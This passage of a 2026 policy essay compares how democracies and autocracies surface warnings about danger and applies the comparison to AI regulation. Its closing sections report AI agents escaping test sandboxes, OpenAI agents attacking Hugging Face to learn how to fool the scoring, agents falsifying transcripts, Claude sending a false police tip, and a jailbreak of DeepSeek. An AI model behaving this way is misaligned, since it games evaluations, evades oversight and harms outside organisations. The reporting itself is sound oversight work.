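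Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". These normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

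Industry came close to preventing this. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and governments hoped European developers could catch up with American ones. Parliament refused, and the final law kept binding duties. Parliament's veto protected regulation in this case, because the three governments could not impose their preference on it.

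Companies had more success with the timetable. In July 2025 more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the law. That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Lobbying was one reason for the delay. Another was that the organizations writing the technical standards were late, and companies could not easily comply without those standards.

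The postponed rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. But the Commission could not fine developers for breaking those duties until August 2026, a year after they took effect, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Commission has been able to impose them for only four months, which is too short to tell whether it would use its powers against a leading American company, especially since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair.

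### What deadlock prevents

A legislature that rarely acts also passes fewer bad laws. If the Senate had accepted the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have taken effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but argues that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. If that is right, deadlock has helped by keeping Congress from passing the draft quickly, but it has also held up a better version.

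The states also give the country more chances to act. If ten states each had an independent 0.2 probability of passing a useful rule in a given year, the probability that at least one would pass is about 0.89. A rule in one large state can be enough, because companies tend to sell the same models nationwide, and several leading developers have their headquarters in California. Having more states also raises the chance of a harmful rule, which is the best argument for preemption. If the ten states likewise each had an independent 0.05 probability of passing a harmful rule, the probability of at least one would be about 0.40.

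Federal legislators can copy what the states try first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the June draft largely adopted the states' definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. The years of federal inaction were therefore less wasted than they look, though they still delayed federal law.

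States cannot do some of the most important tasks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act should help outsiders learn about dangers, but neither lets officials halt a training run. If California claimed that power, a company could move its data centres to Texas. State officials also have no access to the classified tests and intelligence that federal agencies use to judge a model.

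## Secrecy and uncorrected errors in autocracies

Members of Congress have heard many warnings about AI and passed no law to act on them. In an autocracy, the leaders could act, but they may never hear the warning. In the illustrative figures, news of a danger in a closed state had only a 0.4 chance of reaching those in charge. The chance can be that low even when the bureaucracy is fairly honest. If a warning has to pass through four ranks of officials, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If a newspaper also has an independent 0.8 chance of printing the story, the probability rises to 0.88, close to the 0.9 assumed for the open state. Censorship can therefore do more harm than any one dishonest official, because it blocks the route that bypasses all of them.

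### Why bad news stops on the way up

Officials in a hierarchy depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have reason to report meeting their targets. An official who reports a failure may get the blame for it, while one who hides it may have moved to another post before anyone finds out. Once some officials exaggerate, honest ones look incompetent by comparison.

Punishing candour makes this worse because it teaches other people to hide problems. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, retells an account of a 1986 Kremlin meeting at which the head of a nuclear construction project told ministers that their deadline was unrealistic. They sidelined him, and he reportedly muttered, "We lie and teach others to lie."

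Without a free press or an opposition, a ruler has few independent sources to check official reports against. Praise is also hard to interpret. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argued that dictators cannot tell whether people support them sincerely or out of fear. In his example, the emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and when Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

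Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model this idea in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* In their model, the public always shows support for a popular ruler, and shows support for an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression. A ruler who initially thinks he is popular with probability *p* should revise that to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) when he sees public support. Suppose *p* is 0.4. Under mild repression (*q* = 0.1), seeing support raises his estimate to 0.87. Under harsh repression (*q* = 0.9), it raises his estimate only to 0.43, so he learns almost nothing.

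A ruler who can't tell whether he faces a threat must either mobilize his security forces, perhaps needlessly, or do nothing and risk his rule. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist leader, expected applause when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989. The crowd jeered instead, and he was dead within four days. But repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure. In the model, the most repressive rulers can mobilize easily, so they mobilize whatever the crowd does.

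A leader who receives safety reports on AI has a similar problem. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that officials describe every safe model as safe. If they also describe nine out of ten dangerous models as safe, a favourable report lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 9%. If officials were honest and missed only one dangerous model in ten, it would fall to about 1%. The repressive ruler's solution of acting regardless of the evidence would mean halting every model, which is far more expensive than sending troops into a square.

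Rulers may also choose advisers who are bad at spotting danger. Egorov and Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, argue that a competent adviser is better at judging which plot against the ruler might succeed, and is therefore more dangerous to employ. Weak rulers in particular prefer loyal but mediocre advisers. For AI, that could mean a safety agency run by people who would never embarrass the leader and could not understand a technical warning.

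### Why known errors survive

A known mistake can go uncorrected if admitting it is too risky for everyone involved. When a ruler has staked his standing on a policy, evidence against the policy is also evidence against him, and a critic who turns out to be right looks like a possible successor. Officials who praised the policy would also have to explain why they did. Admitting the mistake becomes riskier as the damage grows, so the longer they delay, the more reason they have to continue.

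Soviet biology is a clear example of political support protecting an error. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and promised larger harvests. Many Soviet biologists knew he was wrong, but Stalin backed him in 1948, and officials dismissed geneticists and closed their laboratories. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev, who also supported him, lost power in 1964.

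Elected leaders defend bad policies too, but their opponents gain by attacking those policies and can drop them after winning office. In an institutionalized autocracy, senior colleagues may be able to force the leader to correct a bad policy, but under personalist rule they would risk their careers or their lives by trying.

### Measuring the exaggeration

Researchers find it hard to measure how much governments lie because they often rely on those same governments for data. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) avoids this problem by using satellite measurements of light at night, which generally increases as an economy grows. It compares changes in light with reported growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. If autocracies and democracies reported equally honestly, the same increase in light should, on average, go with the same increase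 in reported GDP.

The same increase in night-time light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%, in the Becker Friedman Institute's example. The gap remained when Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure and development, which might have explained it if autocracies had more growth in activities that produce little light. It was larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating or faced weaker constraints.

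Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, which the trading partner also records. They mostly exaggerated public investment and government consumption. This suggests that external checks can keep even an undemocratic government fairly honest, at least about what outsiders can see.

Ho Fai Chan and colleagues, who also used night lights, found that democratic governments overstate growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1% comes before a rise of about 0.5% in support for the incumbent. Elections thus give leaders a reason to lie, though they also give them a reason to fear being caught. Martinez's result is about the difference between regimes, so it could hold even if no government reported its figures fully honestly.

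### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China very quickly and merge its farms into communes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates that between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed.

Mao had already humiliated or removed colleagues who urged caution, and local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that the highest claimed wheat yield rose from about 15 tonnes a hectare in early June 1958 to 64 in September, more than three times today's world record. All 22 provinces in the paper's data overstated that year's grain output. Jilin did so the least, by 13%, Sichuan by 100% and Shandong by 308%.

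The leaders knew some of this was false. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration, estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. The government believed China had a surplus, so it cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959 and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes. Output fell by 15% that year.

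Fan and colleagues compared how much grain Beijing decided to move out of each province with how much provincial officials decided to sell back to the villages. By 1959 the officials were already selling more back in the worst-hit provinces, but Beijing did not systematically favour those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine long before the central government did.

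But Beijing received enough warnings of famine in 1959 to justify an investigation. In April, Mao circulated figures showing that about 25 million people in fifteen provinces had no food. When local officials reported shortages that year, the central government told them to find solutions, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control. In July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap and the false harvest reports in a letter to Mao. Peng was the most senior person to give a warning, and Mao purged him. Frightened officials kept reporting large harvests and hiding the deaths.

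Meng and colleagues put more weight on how the state collected grain. They calculate that rural areas kept almost three times as much food in 1959 as their people needed to survive, so the famine must have resulted largely from unequal distribution. Beijing set each region's quota in advance, usually based on harvests from at least two years earlier, and took a larger share from productive regions. Harvests in those regions then fell furthest short of planners' expectations, so the state took too much of their grain and their death rates were higher. The researchers estimate that this system explains 32% to 43% of the deaths.

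The government used fixed quotas partly because some officials under-reported harvests to keep grain, while others over-reported them to win promotion. A quota that did not depend on the latest reports gave both groups less reason to lie. But fixed quotas also left the government unable to respond when a harvest failed. Fan and colleagues object that Beijing had reduced quotas for flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956 and could have done so again if it had understood the situation. In both accounts, the central government lacked reliable figures.

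In late 1960, after news of mass deaths in one prefecture reached Mao, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Large-scale relief began the next year. China's poverty and shortage of statisticians also helped delay relief, so autocracy was not the only cause. India was similarly poor but has had no famine on this scale since independence. The economist Amartya Sen credited its elections and free press, though he noted that they had done much less about chronic hunger, which rarely makes headlines.

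### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine triggered an emergency shutdown during a test, and within seconds the reactor exploded. A later review by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. The control rods had graphite sections attached, so inserting them from their highest position could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

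Engineers had discovered this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* adds that tests that December found the same effect in the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The IAEA reports that the chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised design changes, but never made them. Many of those who knew apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The news had reached other plants, but not anyone who had both the power to demand repairs and a reason to do so.

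About ten weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the Politburo tried to find out what had gone wrong. Chernyaev (1986), an aide to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, recorded the discussion in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*. One official admitted that nobody had studied a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant or a similar one at Chernobyl in 1982. Another, asked if he had known that the reactor was unreliable, replied, "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers." The chemist Valery Legasov said that the reactor type's weak spot had been known for 15 years, according to the working record in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986).

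Gorbachev also recalled that Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's designer, had raised concerns about nuclear power years earlier, and that officials had humiliated him for it in front of foreign journalists. Gorbachev said the leadership could have prevented the accident if it had received correct and timely information. That may be true, but his party had built the system in which officials humiliated Dollezhal, and rulers have an interest in blaming their subordinates, as China's leaders also did after the famine.

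The government was slow to tell the public about the explosion, and it had lied about an anthrax leak from a biological weapons plant in 1979. Officials began evacuating the nearest town about 36 hours after the explosion, and Moscow announced the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That August, Soviet experts presented a 382-page report that stressed the operators' negligence but conceded some design flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the control-rod effect abroad until 1987. The IAEA based its first account on Soviet information and did not publish a corrected one until 1992.

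Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American companies had also failed to warn operators about a similar valve failure at another plant. But a presidential commission published a critical report on the accident within seven months. The two cases differ more in how quickly outsiders could learn the causes than in what happened beforehand.

### Substitutes for a free press

Autocrats know that their subordinates mislead them, and many have set up other ways to get information. In China, journalists at the state news agency Xinhua write confidential bulletins for officials on subjects that censors keep out of the newspapers. Leaders can learn of a scandal this way without letting the public organize around it. But the journalists work for the same Party as the officials they write about, and Xinhua was already producing such bulletins during the famine. After the SARS epidemic of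 2003, China gave hospitals a system for reporting outbreaks directly to Beijing, but officials in Wuhan kept early COVID-19 cases out of it.

Protests can also inform a ruler. Peter Lorentzen's *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) argues that China's government gains from tolerating small protests about matters such as unpaid wages or seized land. Protesting has to be somewhat risky, so that only people with serious grievances do it. The government can then compensate them and punish the local officials responsible, provided the protesters do not challenge the Party or join with people elsewhere. This works for harms that people experience directly, but they will not protest about a dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model unless somebody inside the laboratory has told them about it.

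A partly free press can expose local officials without threatening the ruler, at least for a time. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that dictators need journalists to monitor the bureaucracy, but fear that the same journalists will help citizens unite against them. A ruler with plenty of oil can do without an efficient bureaucracy, so he has less reason to take that risk. In their data, the press was less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones, as the theory predicts. But a ruler who allows some press freedom can also withdraw it, and he is most likely to do so when discontent is high, which may be when he most needs accurate news.

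China's automatic pollution monitors provide the best evidence that technology can help. Cities used to collect their own air-quality data and send it to Beijing without outside checks. From 2012, the central government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after 123 cities switched to automatic monitoring.

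Reported levels of PM10 (small airborne particles) rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level reported afterwards. This implies that cities had been hiding around a third of the pollution. Satellite readings showed no jump on the same dates, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found statistically significant under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities they could examine separately. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the false figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

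Local officials soon found ways to influence the new system. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private companies. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began awarding other contracts to the company that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%, and the increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a contract, reported pollution fell while satellite readings did not change. In cities that awarded these contracts, Fisman and colleagues estimate that the collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform.

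Beijing had strong reasons to want accurate pollution data. People could see the smog, and the US Embassy had been publishing its own readings since 2008, which were typically higher than the official ones and made the public distrust the official figures. AI regulators have no equivalent of visible smog or independent readings to alert them to hidden abilities in a model. They can measure the power a data centre uses, but no instrument can show whether a model is hiding what it can do.

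### What Chinese AI developers disclose

Chinese AI companies generally tell regulators more about safety than they tell the public. A company has to give CAC its security assessment when it files a chatbot, but CAC publishes little beyond the names of the service and its developer. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for risks and be more transparent. The commitments did not specify which test results the companies had to publish.

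DeepSeek has disclosed more about its technology than about its dangers. When it released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the model's weights and a paper detailing its training, but no tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In a version of the paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek added a safety evaluation and acknowledged that open models are easier to jailbreak. The South China Morning Post reported the same year, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had also tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published those results.

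Silence is therefore poor evidence that a company does no testing, and outsiders have no good way to find out. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on safety and failed only DeepSeek and Zhipu. It relied heavily on published information, so a company that tested carefully but said nothing about it could score as badly as one that did not test.

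Other Chinese organizations have published more. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, released a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then reported tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed its "red lines" for intolerable risk, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had passed its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. Concordia later began publishing regular comparisons of dozens of models.

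These reports show that Chinese researchers can discuss catastrophic AI risk openly despite state censorship. The subject is relatively safe for now because the government's own framework lists many of the same dangers. A report could be much riskier to publish if it accused a leading Chinese company of hiding an accident or implied that the AI+ programme was a mistake. Both organizations also mostly test models that are already available, so they might not learn of a danger inside a laboratory.

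Foreigners can test Chinese models without Beijing's permission when the weights are open. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that a common jailbreak made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI works for a rival government, but anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test. As with trade statistics, a false claim about such a model is risky because foreigners can check it. However, they cannot verify what happened during training or test models the company has not released.

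### Reports that only the state sees

China requires companies to report many technical problems to the government. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its product must tell the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix is available, or share unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker.

In November 2021, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program built into software around the world. Alibaba's cloud company reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal practice. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry as well. An engineer in China who finds a flaw in a widely used AI model now has good reason to tell the state first.

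Since November 2025, CAC has also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Operators would probably have to report an AI agent that broke into a power company's network, but probably not a model that deceived its testers without damaging any network.

Confidential reporting has advantages. Publishing the details of a jailbreak or a biological test could help an attacker, and companies may be more candid when their competitors cannot read the report. Democracies also use confidential reporting. California keeps the incident reports it receives under SB 53 confidential, and American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. But NASA publishes the pilots' reports with identifying details removed, so that other pilots can learn from them.

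A report sent only to a regulator is useful only if the regulator understands it and wants to act. A representative of the Soviet nuclear oversight agency told the Politburo that the agency had never gone back to analyse the defects in Chernobyl's design, though officials knew of some of them when they approved it. A regulator may also use the information for other purposes. The Atlantic Council, an American research group, reported in 2023 that China's industry ministry shared its vulnerability reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations and may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unrepaired.

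CAC could reduce these risks without helping attackers by publishing which models failed a test and what their developers had to change. If it kept a failure quiet, an engineer or official who revealed it could face prosecution under China's secrecy laws.

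## Scientists, whistleblowers and the press as early warning

A safety tester at an American AI company who revealed that a new model was dangerous would probably not go to prison. But the tester might lose their job and very valuable shares, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether the warning was true.

A warning works only if someone inside sees the problem and can disclose it without being ruined, an outsider checks it, the news spreads, and someone with authority responds. In the illustration, the open state passed on its warnings with probability 0.9. Events in 2026 suggest that this figure is too high for dangers inside AI companies.

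### Who exposes what companies hide

Some of the best statistics on who speaks up come from corporate fraud, where the people who know about the wrongdoing often work for the company and gain from its success. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Leaving aside cases that the companies' own managers revealed, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, and industry regulators and other non-financial agencies 13%. Auditors exposed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%, so the two groups that are supposed to look for fraud together exposed no more of the cases than employees did.

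A government that silenced employees and the media would therefore lose about 30% of these discoveries, and probably more, because financial analysts and rival companies also learn from what journalists and insiders reveal.

Money affects who comes forward. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Without a reward, employees usually lost more than they gained by speaking up. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties.

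These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same researchers estimated that about two-thirds of frauds at large American companies never come to light, even though the United States has a free press, independent courts and cash rewards for whistleblowers. AI dangers may be harder to expose because an unreleased model, unlike much fraud, leaves no traces in accounts that outsiders can read.

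### What speaking costs

Suppose again that five employees know about a danger and each independently has a 0.2 probability of speaking out. The probability that the public hears of it is then 0.67. If the threat of losing their shares cuts each person's probability to 0.05, the public's chance of hearing falls to 0.23. If each person's probability stays at 0.2 but the company lets only two people know, it falls to 0.36. AI companies have a good reason to limit access, because it makes their models harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer people who could raise an alarm.

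In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologized and the company had released former staff from the promise.

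In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had discouraged employees from talking to regulators.

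Employees without such a contract still have to protect trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but the immunity doesn't cover giving the same document to a journalist. Disclosing classified information is riskier still. An official who published results from the classified tests behind the government's voluntary vetting could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country, since those on the common H-1B work visa generally have 60 days to find another employer.

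### Legal protection

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and building a dangerous AI model is generally legal. An engineer who reports a false invoice could therefore have more legal protection than one who reports that a model might help someone make a pathogen. California has partly closed this gap, and a bill in Congress would go further.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it |
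|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Inside the company, state attorney general, federal authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | Serious danger to the public, security flaws, or breaches of federal law | Inside the company, federal officials, Congress |
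| EU Whistleblower Directive (applied to the AI Act since August 2026) | Employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | Inside the company, authorities, and in some cases the public |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or use a contract to prevent the report, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else isn't covered, and neither is a contractor. The danger must also be extreme, since the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

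Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with members of both parties. The bill would void any agreement to waive its protections and let employees who suffered retaliation seek their old job and double back pay. It offers no rewards for reporting. Double back pay might not compensate an employee who risked losing several million dollars in company shares.

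The European directive is the only one of the three that protects people who go to the press, provided the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The employee must also be reporting a breach of the law, and because of the AI Act's research exemption, much of what happens inside a laboratory would not count as a breach.

Autocracies can protect some whistleblowers too. The Chinese government wants to hear about corporate misconduct while controlling who else learns of it. In 2019 China's State Council called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations by companies. A few months later, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus.

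### Checking a warning

Insiders who sincerely warn of a danger can be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have since cited the episode as a false alarm.

An outside check can make employees' warnings more useful. Suppose that one unreleased model in twenty is dangerous, and that employees flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has only about a 32% chance of being dangerous, which many officials would consider too low to justify stopping a valuable product. An independent test with the same error rates would raise that chance to 81% if it confirmed the warning, or lower it to 5% if it contradicted the warning. The test helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes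 as the employees.

Britain's AISI and the American CAISI run such tests. Both obtain unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse them access or limit what they see. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than a government tester. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and envisage outside tests of open models. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside companies, but Beijing has not proposed this.

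The British and American institutes can work quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, Kimi completed an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was still well behind the best American models.

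The public had an independent assessment before the deadline for publishing the weights, but neither institute's government had authority over Moonshot. The Chinese government did, but it had no comparable public tester. Moonshot has since released the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In August a private company, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and looked online for the answers to the test. Some news reports described this as an escape from an AISI test, because the company had built the environment with AISI's Inspect software. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the network settings had left a way out. Frontier Security's chief executive thought Kimi's use of this gap suggested weak internal guardrails. But American models behaved similarly that summer, so the case is weak evidence about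 Chinese models in particular.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the most serious case of 2026, the first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data.

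An internal monitor at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and the company disclosed this the next day. OpenAI has admitted that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. Whistleblower protection could not have helped, because employees cannot report an attack they have not noticed.

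Hugging Face was free to announce that it had been attacked. A Chinese network operator would have had to report a serious intrusion to CAC within hours, so Beijing might well have heard of a similar attack sooner than Washington did, but the operator might not have been free to tell everyone else. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more restricted American models were less useful.

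OpenAI then invited outsiders to study its agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at the company. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

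METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, examines an attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Guarding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

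The investigation also showed how hard it is to check an incident from outside. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own systems, and its planned remedies. METR therefore could not judge whether those remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. METR found that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

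METR acknowledged in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Chinese cities influenced their pollution monitors by giving them contracts. METR took no money, but it still depends on companies for access, and a body with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back.

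California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate OpenAI without an invitation. He announced an investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports one of the complaint's most important allegations, that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

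If that is right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents. In the illustrative figures, cutting the open state's chance of passing on a warning from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce its chance of preventing the harm from 0.22 to 0.12, below the closed state's 0.18. The closed state's figure may also be too high for AI, since no independent prosecutor there could publish what a company had kept quiet.

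Reporting rules might not have helped. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the July breach met neither test.

### Anthropic's audits and the false police tip

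The breach led Anthropic to check its records of 141,006 evaluations for similar problems. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the networks of three organizations, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet, all during evaluations by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured.

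On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about milder behaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

One of these agencies was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

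The tip did little harm, but the delay in tracing it is a bad sign, because an AI system that was trying to cause damage could do a great deal in that time. The police had the tip in their records throughout but had no particular reason to suspect that an AI system had written it. Only Anthropic could make that connection, and it took more than two months to do so.

The disclosure had results. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

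Anthropic's openness also makes it look worse than a company that searches or publishes less. Openness has the same effect on countries. Outsiders know of many more incidents at American laboratories than at Chinese ones, but this is poor evidence that American laboratories are more careless.

### Fears about unreleased models

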